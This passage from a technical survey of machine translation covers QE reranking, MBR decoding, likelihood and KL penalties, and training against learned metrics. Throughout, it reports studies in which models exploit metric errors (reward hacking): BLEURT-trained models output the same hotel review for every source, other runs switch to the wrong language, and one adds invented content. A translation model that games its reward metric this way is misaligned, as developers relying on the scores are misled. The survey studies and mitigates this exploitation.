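Source-based MBR decoding needs $KN$ metric calls, so its cost grows linearly with the number of candidates, as in QE reranking, and not quadratically, as in standard MBR decoding. Lyu and colleagues measured the time to choose a translation on one Nvidia H100 processor, not counting the time to generate candidates:

| Method | Metric calls | Calls for 400 candidates | Seconds per sentence |
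|---|---|---|---|
| QE reranking | $N$ | 400 | 0.21 |
| Source-based MBR, 17 sources | $17N$ | 6,800 | 3.56, plus 0.13 for paraphrasing |
| MBR with COMET, computed directly | $N^2$ | 160,000 | 135.29 |
| MBR with COMET, reusing encodings | $N^2$ | 160,000 | 0.32 |

Reusing COMET's sentence encodings makes MBR decoding over 400 times faster, which is almost as fast as QE reranking. The number of comparisons is still quadratic, but each one needs only a small network. COMETKiwi encodes the source and the translation together, so source-based MBR decoding has to run the full model for every pair and is about eleven times slower than optimized standard MBR decoding.

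MetricX allows no such shortcut, so the number of calls still grows quadratically. Using QE to choose 17 pseudo-references would cut the calls from 160,000 to 7,200, including the QE calls. Taking pseudo-references from a second system would require $256N$ calls, or $64N$ with the smaller set that worked about as well, plus the time to run another translation model.

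## Keeping the model's likelihood in the decoding objective

QE reranking can output a candidate that the model would almost never produce again. Adding the translation model's own probability to the objective discourages this, because an improbable candidate then needs a higher metric score to win:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; s(h) + \lambda \log p(h \mid x).$$

Here $s(h)$ is the metric score, either a QE score or an average utility, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses. At $\lambda = 0$ the decoder uses only the metric score, and at a very large $\lambda$ it outputs the most probable candidate. The extra term adds almost no computation, since the model already computes these probabilities while it samples, but the developer needs access to them.

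### Length and the choice of weight

The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. None of these is positive, so the sum falls as the output gets longer. If tokens average −0.5, a complete translation of 40 tokens has a log-probability of −20, and one that stops halfway has about −10. Ranking translations by this sum therefore favours omissions. Length normalization divides the sum by the number of tokens, which gives both translations −0.5. *Quality-Aware Decoding* normalizes both parts of its objective in this way and adds them with weights $\alpha$ for likelihood and $1 - \alpha$ for quality.

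Developers can't use the optimized metric to choose $\lambda$, because raising $\lambda$ never increases the winner's metric score, so 0 would always look at least as good as any other value. Instead, they try a range of weights on development data and keep the one that does best on another measure, ideally human ratings. The likelihood weight in the tuned reranker from 2022 was chosen using a reference-based metric. The right value also depends on the metric's scale, because a weight that suits MetricX would make the likelihood term outweigh the COMET score.

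The useful range can be narrow. The German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen" uses an idiom to say that an outbreak was predictable. Freitag and colleagues report that their model gave a log-probability of −2.8 to the literal beam search output, with "with announcement", and −18.1 to a human translation with "predictably". Suppose that the model samples both, along with a fluent sentence that invents an official warning. The third log-probability and all the metric scores below are invented:

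| Candidate | Metric | Log-probability | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outbreak came "with announcement". | 0.60 | −2.8 | 0.60 | 0.57 | **0.54** |
| The outbreak occurred "predictably". | 0.85 | −18.1 | 0.85 | **0.67** | 0.49 |
| The outbreak came just as the authorities had announced it would. | 0.92 | −30.0 | **0.92** | 0.62 | 0.32 |

With no likelihood term, the decoder selects the translation with the invented warning. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.01$ it selects the correct translation, but at 0.02 it selects neither. It selects the correct translation only when $\lambda$ is between about 0.006 and 0.016.

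With length normalization, no weight selects the correct translation, because the invented warning scores higher on both terms. The correct translation has 7 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks, and averages −2.6 per token, while the invented warning has 12 and averages −2.5.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The weighted objective is closely related to the KL-penalized objective from training. Suppose that the decoder draws its output at random from a distribution $p$, and that we want the $p$ with the highest expected score after a penalty for moving away from the model:

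$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, s(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{model}}(y)}.$$

Putting the score inside the logarithm gives

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{model}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{model}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

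The first term of $J$ doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the optimum. If the developer sets a hard limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it, the solution has the same form, and a tighter limit corresponds to a larger $\beta$.

A large $\beta$ makes the exponential factor nearly equal for all outputs, so $p^*$ approaches the model's own distribution. A small $\beta$ concentrates $p^*$ on the highest-scoring outputs that the model can produce at all, including ones too rare to appear among 128 samples. In the example, at $\beta = 0.01$ the correct translation is about 130 times as probable under $p^*$ as the invented warning, but at $\beta = 0.005$ the invented warning is about 8 times as probable as the correct translation.

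Taking the logarithm of $p^*$ shows that its most probable output maximizes $s(y) + \beta \log p_{\text{model}}(y)$, which is the weighted objective with $\lambda = \beta$. Sampling from $p^*$ and maximizing the weighted objective differ most when the weight is large. The first then gives an ordinary sample from the model, while the second gives the model's most probable output, which for some translation models is an empty string. Adding a likelihood term can also count likelihood twice, because candidates sampled from the model already reflect its probabilities. Choosing among these candidates at random in proportion to $e^{s/\beta}$ therefore approximates $p^*$ without the extra term.

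Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, use an earlier theorem to explain why the penalty might protect against exploitation. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which the metric overrates $y$. Maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case expected quality over all errors that satisfy

$$\sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

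For a single output, this allows an error of at most $-\beta \log p_{\text{model}}(y)$, which is the amount the weighted objective deducts. With $\beta = 0.01$, the metric could overrate the invented warning by up to 0.30 and the literal translation by up to 0.03. The guarantee applies to sampling from $p^*$ and doesn't carry over directly to picking a single best candidate. It also helps only if real metric errors follow this pattern, in which improbable outputs can be overrated much more than probable ones.

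### Improbable translations that people preferred

The main evidence against a likelihood term comes from the 2021 experiments by Freitag and colleagues. They computed the average log-probability of each method's English–German outputs under the translation model, and professional translators judged quality in two ways, with MQM errors and with a rating from 0 to 6:

| Output | Log-probability | MQM (lower is better) | Rating (higher is better) |
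|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −11.5 | 2.03 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEU | −11.2 | 1.86 | |
| MBR with YiSi | −11.4 | 2.45 | |
| MBR with chrF | −13.2 | 2.14 | |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | −18.7 | 1.57 | |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | −24.4 | 1.66 | 4.67 |
| QE reranking, COMET-QE 2020 | −31.7 | | 4.05 |
| QE reranking, COMET-QE 2021 | −32.8 | | 3.44 |
| Human translation | −38.0 | 0.39 | |

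Both BLEURT versions selected translations that were much less probable than beam search's but had significantly lower error scores. Much of the improvement was in accuracy. With the newer version, major errors from terms that didn't fit the context fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7. For German–English, log-probability also fell, from −6.1 to −12.2, and the error score improved from 0.35 to 0.27, but this improvement wasn't statistically significant.

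A likelihood term strong enough to change the output would have lost some of these gains. On English–German, decoding with the newer BLEURT version raised the BLEURT score by 7.4 points and lowered log-probability by 12.9. Going by these averages, a likelihood weight above roughly 0.6 BLEURT points per unit of log-probability would have favoured the beam search output, which raters liked less.

The researchers also tried using likelihood to shorten the list of 1,000 samples. Keeping the most probable samples gave worse BLEURT scores than keeping a random subset. BLEURT was also the utility, so this result alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with the human ratings.

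The QE outputs were less probable than BLEURT's choices and worse than beam search, and the researchers found that some were unrelated to the source, so low likelihood can still look like a warning sign. But the human translation was even less probable and had by far the lowest error score. A likelihood threshold that excluded the average QE choice would also exclude the average human translation.

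These results come from a conventional translation model and may hold less strongly now. In the 2024 Gemini experiments by Kovacs and colleagues, MBR decoding with a single neural metric no longer beat greedy decoding, so adding a likelihood term would probably have lost less quality there.

### When likelihood separates exploitation from improvement

Adding the model's likelihood to the decoding objective helps only if, among candidates with the same metric score, the less probable ones are worse on average. If expected quality is roughly $a\,s + b \log p$, where $s$ is the metric score, $p$ is the model's probability for the candidate, and $a$ is positive, then this condition means that $b$ is positive, and the best weight on $\log p$ relative to $s$ is $\lambda = b/a$.

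Keeping the model's likelihood in the objective is most likely to help when the candidates include many bad samples and the metric sometimes overrates them. Text unrelated to the source is usually improbable under the model, so even a small weight on likelihood could keep it from being selected. But the likelihood term also favors errors that have high probability under the model, which can include copies of the source, translations that stop early and false friends such as "eventually" for "eventuell".

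Correct translations can also be improbable because there are many ways to phrase them. *Quality-Aware Decoding* gives an English–German example where "Department of Homeland Security" should become "Ministerium für Innere Sicherheit". The translation model split its probability between two correct ways of starting "Innere", as "Inn" or "Inner", so the incorrect lower-case "inn" was the most probable single token. None of the 25 best beam search outputs contained the correct name. A quality score doesn't have this problem, because several continuations can all score highly.

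The same 2025 work measured how well likelihood predicts quality for a current kind of model, the 7-billion-parameter translation model Tower. On WMT 2023 English–German translations, these were the correlations with human scores:

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Tower's average log-probability | 32.3 | 16.7 |
| COMET-QE | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| COMET-QE, larger model | 41.2 | 42.2 |
| Tower adapted to predict token errors | 40.6 | 34.0 |

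Log-probability has a much higher Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of differences, than Spearman correlation, which depends only on order. One explanation is that likelihood identifies some very bad translations but does little to rank the rest. If so, it would be more useful for mildly penalizing extreme candidates than for choosing between good ones. A more direct test would be to have people rate the outputs that one metric selects at several values of $\lambda$.

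The decoder in that work combines likelihood with the adapted Tower's quality score at every step of beam search. On English–German, it reached an xCOMET score of 88.95, compared with 87.79 for reranking 25 finished outputs with a smaller xCOMET model, and its MetricX error score was 2.12, compared with 2.37. The gains on Chinese–English were smaller (89.82 against 89.49, and 2.26 against 2.30). This experiment compares using QE during the search with using it afterward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood term. The evaluation used only learned metrics, so it can't show whether exploitation fell.

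### Weighting the pseudo-references

Standard MBR decoding uses likelihood indirectly, because probable outputs turn up more often among the pseudo-references. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, replace these counts with the model's actual probabilities. They remove duplicates from the pseudo-references, leaving a set $R'$, and choose

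$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \sum_{r \in R'} p(r \mid x)\, u(h, r).$$

In the researchers' example, the model produces "But telling the truth is not a crime" twice, the same sentence with "However" instead of "But" twice, and a third version once. Counting gives the three versions weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The model's probabilities for them are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. The researchers prove that no other weights on the sampled texts have a lower KL divergence from the model's distribution than these rescaled probabilities. In practice, counting needed about twice as many samples to get equally close to that distribution.

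Weighting pseudo-references by model probability doesn't directly penalize an improbable candidate, because each weight depends on the probability of the pseudo-reference $r$. If the metric gives a candidate 0.90 against every other sample, its average stays near 0.90 under any weights. The candidate's own probability affects only how much its comparison with itself counts. In the earlier example of "It is raining ropes", with the metric's error included, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 lower the literal candidate's average from 0.81 to 0.76, and the correct translation is selected. This happens only because the self-comparison now counts for a tenth of the total instead of a third. With 128 samples, it would count for less than 1% even under equal weights, so lowering its weight would barely change the average.

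The weights can also become very uneven. Three pseudo-references with log-probabilities of −10, −13 and −16 get weights of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The decoder then mostly selects the candidate closest to the most probable sample, so any error in that sample has more influence on the choice. Short outputs also gain influence, and on the summarization set XSum, average length relative to the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.78. Multiplying each probability by $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the pseudo-reference's length, brought the ratio back up to 0.85.

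With BERTScore as the utility, model-based weighting improved BLEU over standard MBR decoding in 43 of 56 translation settings, and the variant with the length correction did so in 47. Twelve of the 13 settings without an improvement used ancestral sampling, which draws tokens from the model's full distribution without discarding improbable ones. The effects were mostly small, and with learned metrics they were mixed:

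| Language pair and utility | Score shown | Standard | Model-based | With length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, BERTScore, 256 samples | BLEU | 35.77 | 35.86 | 35.84 |
| German–English, COMET | COMET | 85.75 | 85.84 | 85.82 |
| German–English, BLEURT | BLEURT | 28.31 | 26.92 | 28.03 |
| Russian–English, BLEURT | BLEURT | 31.14 | 29.42 | 31.27 |
| French–English, BERTScore, TowerInstruct-7B | COMET | 85.47 | 86.55 | 86.55 |
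| French–English, BERTScore, ALMA-7B-R | COMET | 84.65 | 84.52 | 84.39 |

The last two rows use language models specialized for translation, and only one of them benefited. The BLEU gains may also overstate the method's benefit, since BLEU tends to reward the most common wording, which probability weights also favour. None of these figures measures exploitation, and a later comparison found that model-based MBR decoding still overfitted its utility.

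### Similarity instead of probability

Best-of-N sampling is the chat-model counterpart of QE reranking. It samples $N$ responses and outputs the one with the highest score from a reward model $q$. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, first tried adding a log-probability term to it and found only a marginal improvement. They then replaced that term with the MBR objective:

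$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; q(x, h) + \beta\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{r \in H} u(h, r),$$

where $u$ is the similarity between two responses' embeddings. At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary best-of-N sampling, and at a very large $\beta$ it is MBR decoding.

Embedding similarity handles small changes of wording better than log-probability does. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" have separate probabilities but nearly identical embeddings. Log-probability also varies widely between chat responses. For 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors, the KL term ranged from 627 to 5,870. Much of that range probably reflects length, so a length-normalized term might have done better.

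The researchers also checked whether log-probability or the MBR objective better identifies unusual responses. Log-probability had almost no correlation with a response's distance from the centre of the samples (about 0.1), while the MBR objective's correlation was between −0.57 and −0.85, depending on how many dimensions they used. The comparison somewhat favours the MBR objective, because they used the same embeddings to calculate its similarity scores and the distance.

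In the main experiments, the researchers sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and selected among them with three weak reward models. A stronger reward model, Eurus, served as a proxy for human judgement. The combined objective beat both best-of-N sampling and MBR decoding in most settings. It scored lower than best-of-N sampling on the weak reward models but higher on Eurus, as we would expect if exploitation had fallen. The advantage was largest with many samples and inaccurate reward models. It disappeared when the reward model was trained on 4,000 examples from the same preference data as the judging model in that test.

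Eurus was also used in choosing $\beta$ on the development data, and no people rated the responses, so an error in Eurus could affect both the tuning and the result. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20 across datasets and reward models, but tuning on ten development examples was enough to beat best-of-N sampling.

The false-friend example suggests how this could work in translation. QE reranking selected the translation with the invented condition about the weather, and MBR decoding selected the one with "eventually". Adding $\beta$ times the average utility to the QE score selects the correct translation for any $\beta$ between about 0.7 and 6, a much wider range than in the log-probability example. The scores are invented, but the two terms do have different weaknesses. A translation with an error would still be selected if QE misses the error and most samples contain it. Computing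 the average utility also requires comparing all pairs of candidates, and if $u$ is a learned metric, the decoder can exploit its errors too.

Jinnai and colleagues also used the method to build training data. They trained models to prefer the response it selected over the one with the lowest reward, and these models scored higher on Eurus than models trained on responses selected by best-of-N sampling.

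## Likelihood and KL terms when training against a metric

A likelihood term works in decoding because the model stays fixed. Training changes the model's probabilities, so once the model has learned an exploit, the exploit is a probable output and the model's own likelihood no longer penalizes it. The term therefore has to be tied to something that training can't change. Developers use human reference translations, which the model must continue to assign high probability to, and a frozen copy of the starting model, which it must stay close to.

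### The two objectives

Minimum risk training (MRT) is an older way to train a translation model on a metric. For each source $x$ with human reference $y$, the system generates a set of candidates $H$ and computes their expected loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} = \sum_{h \in H} p_\theta(h \mid x)\, \Delta(h, y),$$

where $p_\theta(h \mid x)$ is the model's probability for $h$ relative to the other candidates and $\Delta$ falls as the metric score rises, for instance 1 minus BLEURT. Lowering this loss moves probability from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones. The likelihood anchor adds the ordinary supervised loss on the reference, token by token:

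$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ only the metric matters, and at $\lambda = 0$ the model simply learns to reproduce references.

The KL penalty needs no references. GRPO, the algorithm behind WALAR, samples $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$ for one source and gives each an advantage $A_k$, which is its reward normalized by the group's average and standard deviation. The objective, in the form that Liu and colleagues used for WALAR, is

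$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_k A_k,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_k\big) - \beta D_k\right].$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the current model's probability for $y_k$ divided by the probability under the model that sampled it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipping removes any incentive to raise an output's probability by more than 20% before the model samples again. These increases can still compound, and thirty rounds of 20% multiply a probability by about 237. Only $D_k$ depends on the frozen model.

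### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible output, so GRPO estimates it from the sampled ones. With $u_k = \pi_0(y_k \mid x)/\pi(y_k \mid x)$, the frozen model's probability over the current model's, the estimate is

$$D_k = u_k - \log u_k - 1.$$

The term $-\log u_k$ alone would already average to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. The other two cancel on average, because $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_0(y)/\pi(y) = 1$, but they keep every single estimate from going below zero:

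| Log-probability, current model | Log-probability, frozen model | $-\log u$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | 6 | 5.0 |
| −20 | −21 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | −18 | −2 | 4.4 |

The slope of $D_k$ with respect to $\log \pi(y_k \mid x)$ is $1 - u_k$, assuming that the program differentiates the estimate directly, as the printed objective implies. For an output that training has made far more common, $u_k$ is close to 0 and the slope is close to 1. The penalty therefore pushes against that output with a strength of about $\beta$, however improbable the output was at the start. The advantage pushes the other way with a typical strength of 1, so at $\beta = 0.01$ the metric pushes about a hundred times as hard as the penalty.

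Dividing by the standard deviation makes matters worse late in training. If all the sampled outputs score nearly the same, a tiny difference in score becomes a full-sized advantage, while $\beta$ stays fixed. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, observed this collapse in reward variance and added a small constant to the denominator to keep noise from dominating.

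### What each anchor can block

Suppose a model learns to output the same advertisement for every source with probability 0.9 and otherwise translates as before. The reference's probability falls to a tenth of its earlier value, which raises the likelihood loss for the whole sentence by $\log 10$, or 2.3. Averaged over 25 tokens, the increase is only 0.09 per token, although beam search would now return the advertisement every time. The likelihood loss is high when the model gives the reference very little probability, but it doesn't depend on how the model distributes the rest.

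If the frozen model assigns the advertisement a log-probability of −100, the exact KL divergence is about 90, and even a small $\beta$ penalizes the exploit heavily. GRPO's estimate has the same average value, but its slope is capped, which removes much of this protection.

A KL penalty only weakly discourages exploits that the starting model already produces. If a fault appears in a share $q$ of the frozen model's samples, it can spread to every sample at a divergence of $\log(1/q)$, which is 2.3 for a fault in one sample out of ten. Wrong-language output, copies of the source and early stopping are often faults of this kind. The likelihood term is better suited to preventing them, because the reference translation is complete and in the right language even where the starting model's output often isn't.

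Neither the likelihood term nor the KL term does much to prevent small errors of meaning. Changing "may come" to "will eventually come" alters only a few tokens, and a model prone to this error already gives the wrong version plenty of probability. If the metric scores the wrong version higher, a penalty weak enough to allow real improvements will probably allow this error too.

### Hotel reviews from BLEURT

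Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used MRT to study how optimizing for different metrics affects a translation model. They trained small conventional models on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs in six directions (English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish). They then fine-tuned each model on one metric at a time, generating 12 candidates per source by beam search and keeping the checkpoint that scored highest on that metric.

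Besides BLEU, BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore, they tested UniTE, a learned metric built on the same pretrained language model as COMET, and BARTScore, which rates a text by how probable the language model BART finds it. On English–German, the scores changed as follows (a fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative):

| Optimized metric | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
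| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +5% | +4% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −80% | −574% | −397% |

Whatever the source, the model trained on BLEURT produced German text about a hotel with a good location and kind, helpful staff, including the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". Two nearly identical versions accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test outputs. BLEURT scored one such text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call these universal translations. The German–English model trained on BARTScore also produced one, repeating "Mallorca!" a dozen times or more.

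They trace the hotel theme to the parallel training data, which contains many similar hotel reviews. A model can easily produce frequent sentences for unrelated sources, and BLEURT, whose training data partly comes from similar texts, didn't give them low scores. BARTScore's weakness more likely comes from its design, since it measures how easily a model generates a text, and simple repetition is easy to generate. A variant that computes the probability of the reference given the translation had a different flaw: adding a certain suffix to a correct translation didn't lower its score.

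The failure depended on translation direction. When the target was English, training on BLEURT also raised COMET and UniTE. The severe collapses occurred in English–German and English–Chinese. The lack of a collapse with COMET does not show that it is safe to optimize. BLEU fell in all six directions as COMET rose, and the parallel rise in UniTE is weak supporting evidence because COMET and UniTE share a pretrained model.

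### The likelihood and metric-combination remedies

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English–German BLEURT run, the first of which was the mixed loss. As they raised the share of the likelihood term, the falls in the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady while the learned metrics rose. A checkpoint from early in the BLEURT-only run, before the collapse, had larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE but lower BLEU and BERTScore. The likelihood term therefore reduced the rise in learned metrics, and without human ratings we can't tell how much of that rise reflected better translations.

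The second remedy was to train on two metrics at once. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore preserved most of the lexical scores and clearly raised COMET and UniTE. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, slightly more than training on COMET alone, and avoided the drop in BLEU that COMET alone caused. A universal translation that gets a high BLEURT score gets a very low COMET score, so a model trained on both gains little by producing it.

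As a check, the researchers computed the entropy of the test outputs, which is low when a model keeps repeating itself. It was 6.58 bits for the BLEURT-only model and 11.55 for both combinations, the same as for the human references. The maximum for a test set of 3,003 outputs is log₂(3,003), or 11.55 bits, so practically every output from the combinations was different. This rules out universal translations but does not rule out subtler exploitation.

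All of this evidence comes from automatic evaluation of 2023 models, which were far smaller than today's. In 2024, human raters confirmed that combining metrics helps in decoding with Gemini. The WALAR experiments of 2026 showed that training against a newer metric, MetricX-24, can still make a model collapse.

### Penalizing the errors that rules can detect

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used neither anchor. Its method, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), repeatedly samples eight translations of each source, keeps the one with the highest QE score, and fine-tunes on it. The fine-tuning loss is a likelihood loss, but its targets are the model's own selected outputs, so it reinforces the exploit instead of preventing it.

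RAFT is more dangerous than QE reranking with eight candidates because it repeats the selection and trains on the winners. Suppose 1% of samples have a fault that the metric always rates highest. The fault then wins in $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%, of the groups. If each round of training raised the model's fault rate to the share of groups the fault had just won, the fault would win in 47% of the groups in the next round and 99% in the one after. Real training moves more slowly, but He et al. also found that faults could stay rare for much of the training and then surge near the end.

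Most of the faults were translations into the wrong language or translations with invented content. For a Chinese sentence announcing the rules for drinking Red Label whisky, the QE metric COMET-QE gave 2.84 to the correct English translation, 4.58 to a German one, and 5.60 to an English one that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone. The researchers therefore gave a reward of minus infinity to any output in the wrong language or with an unusual ratio of output length to source length, so that RAFT would never select it.

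They tested this with Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, and with NLLB-200-1.3B, after fine-tuning both on parallel data. Each score below is an average over four directions, among English, German and Chinese for the high-resource setting and among English, Ukrainian and Czech for the low-resource one. COMET-QE was the reward:

| Model and setting | BLEURT, start | QE only | With penalty | COMET, start | QE only | With penalty |
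|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Llama-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 74.3 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

Only the last setting ended in collapse, but BLEURT fell while the reward rose in the development curves for three of the four settings. The table understates the problem because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run. On NLLB's low-resource directions, chrF followed the same pattern as BLEURT, falling from 39.5 to 20.7 under QE alone and rising to 49.8 with the penalty.

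The collapse did not show up in COMET scores. On Czech–Ukrainian, training on QE alone raised COMET from 57.3 to 73.8, while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1 and chrF from 25.7 to 10.3, mainly because the model produced output in the wrong language. With the penalty, BLEURT was 55.1 and chrF 43.3, but COMET was only 72.0, so a developer who relied on COMET would have chosen the model trained on QE alone.

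Professional translators judged the penalized Llama-2 model's translations better than or equal to those of its starting point in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. They never saw output from training without the penalty, so these results support the whole method more than the penalty itself.

The two rules don't catch a hallucination of normal length in the right language. With UniTE as the reward and NLLB on the high-resource languages, BLEURT fell slightly without the penalty (from 61.2 to 61.0) and a little more with it (to 60.5), which the researchers attribute to errors the rules don't cover. The penalty also didn't transfer to MRT, where training with it failed to converge stably. The length rule permits only the most common 50% of length ratios in the parallel data, so it must exclude many good translations. RAFT can tolerate this because it needs only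 one acceptable output in eight, but in GRPO a heavy penalty on a correct translation would teach the model to avoid that translation.

Later experiments support the language rule. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), ordinary GRPO on English–Chinese produced non-Chinese output 68.7% of the time, and a large penalty for such output cut this to 1.2%.

### Runs with and without a KL penalty

The published runs cover weights of zero and 0.01, with very different results at each:

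| Run | KL weight | Optimized metric | Off-target metrics | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, NLLB, low-resource | none | COMET-QE | BLEURT 59.4 → 41.4, chrF 39.5 → 20.7 | not rated |
| *MT-R1-Zero*, 3B, English–Chinese | 0 | COMETKiwi | BLEU 15.9 → 24.3, xCOMET 67.1 → 76.9 | automatic metrics only |
| *MT-R1-Zero*, 3B, English–Chinese | 0 | COMETKiwi and BLEU | xCOMET 67.1 → 72.1 | automatic metrics only |
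| Liu and colleagues, MetricX only | 0.01 | MetricX-24, QE mode | spBLEU 18.8 → 3.3 | not rated |
| Liu and colleagues, full WALAR | 0.01 | MetricX-24 with alignment and language checks | spBLEU 18.8 → 20.9 | preferred to the starting model on two pairs |

Liu and colleagues trained all their ablations with the same settings as the main model, including the KL weight of 0.01. The run that ended with 92.4% of its output in the wrong language therefore had a KL penalty throughout, but at that weight the penalty did not prevent exploitation. The slope calculation suggests why, and even the exact divergence would have been a weak penalty. Going from 7.7% to 92.4% wrong-language output requires a divergence of at least 2.1. At a weight of 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.02, which is small compared with rewards that GRPO has scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With a different reward and the same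 KL weight, training produced an improvement that raters noticed instead of the collapse.

*MT-R1-Zero* removed the penalty and didn't collapse. Its COMETKiwi run still shows signs of exploitation, since it ended 12 BLEU points below the run that also rewarded BLEU (24.3 against 36.3), though some of that gap may be legitimate rewording. Training was short, with one pass over about 13,000 examples, and covered only English and Chinese. WALAR trained on 22 source languages and kept only directions in which the starting model scored between 1 and 20 spBLEU, so its model was probably much more likely to produce wrong-language outputs by chance. How readily the starting model produces an exploit, and whether the reward penalizes it, seem to have mattered more here than whether the penalty's weight was 0 or 0.01.

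Training against a purpose-built reward model also failed despite a KL term. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles to those of a weaker model, which it did with 99.5% accuracy, and then trained the weaker model against it with GRPO. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's scores for the trained model approached those for the stronger translations and then fell, and the model began to add content that wasn't in the source. It ended up worse than a model fine-tuned directly on the same sources. The researchers attribute this to the outputs drifting away from those the reward model had seen, and their remedy is to keep retraining the reward model.

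Results with a KL penalty are better when the reward is harder to exploit. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB models with a KL penalty, using as the reward the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, an embedding similarity between source and translation. chrF++, which was not part of the reward, improved on all 13 languages, by up to 5.0 points. For Yoruba with the larger model, however, chrF++ rose by only 0.1 and COMET fell by 0.006, which they take as a sign of reward hacking.

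These runs differ in almost everything, so they can't isolate the effect of the KL term. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues designed a sweep that could, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 and the same reward throughout. Weights from different papers may not be comparable either. As printed, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' penalty inverts the probability ratio used in WALAR's, so it grows exponentially as an output becomes more likely than it was under the frozen model, while WALAR's grows linearly.

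### Where the anchors hold training back

A KL penalty discourages rare improvements as well as rare mistakes. *MT-R1-Zero* dropped it because it tended to keep the model from exploring outputs of different lengths, which mattered for a model that was learning to reason before translating. The penalty does the most harm when the starting model is weak. For example, NLLB had a BLEURT score of 52.5 after fine-tuning on German–English, and RAFT with the penalty for detected errors raised it to 71.8, with a version of COMET-QE trained on MQM data as the reward. A strong KL penalty would have discouraged much of that improvement because it required moving away from the starting model.

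The likelihood term pulls the model toward the references, which helps a weak model but can hold back a strong one. Raters in 2024 found more errors in the human references than in Gemini's greedy output, and a likelihood loss on such references would teach a model of that quality to translate worse. The likelihood term also requires parallel data, which WALAR and RAFT were designed to do without.

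The likelihood term needs an extra pass over the reference, and the KL term needs the frozen model's probability for every sampled output. Training does not require storing a second model. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, known as adapters, and switched them off to recover the frozen model. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter version this way needed about 6 gigabytes of GPU memory.

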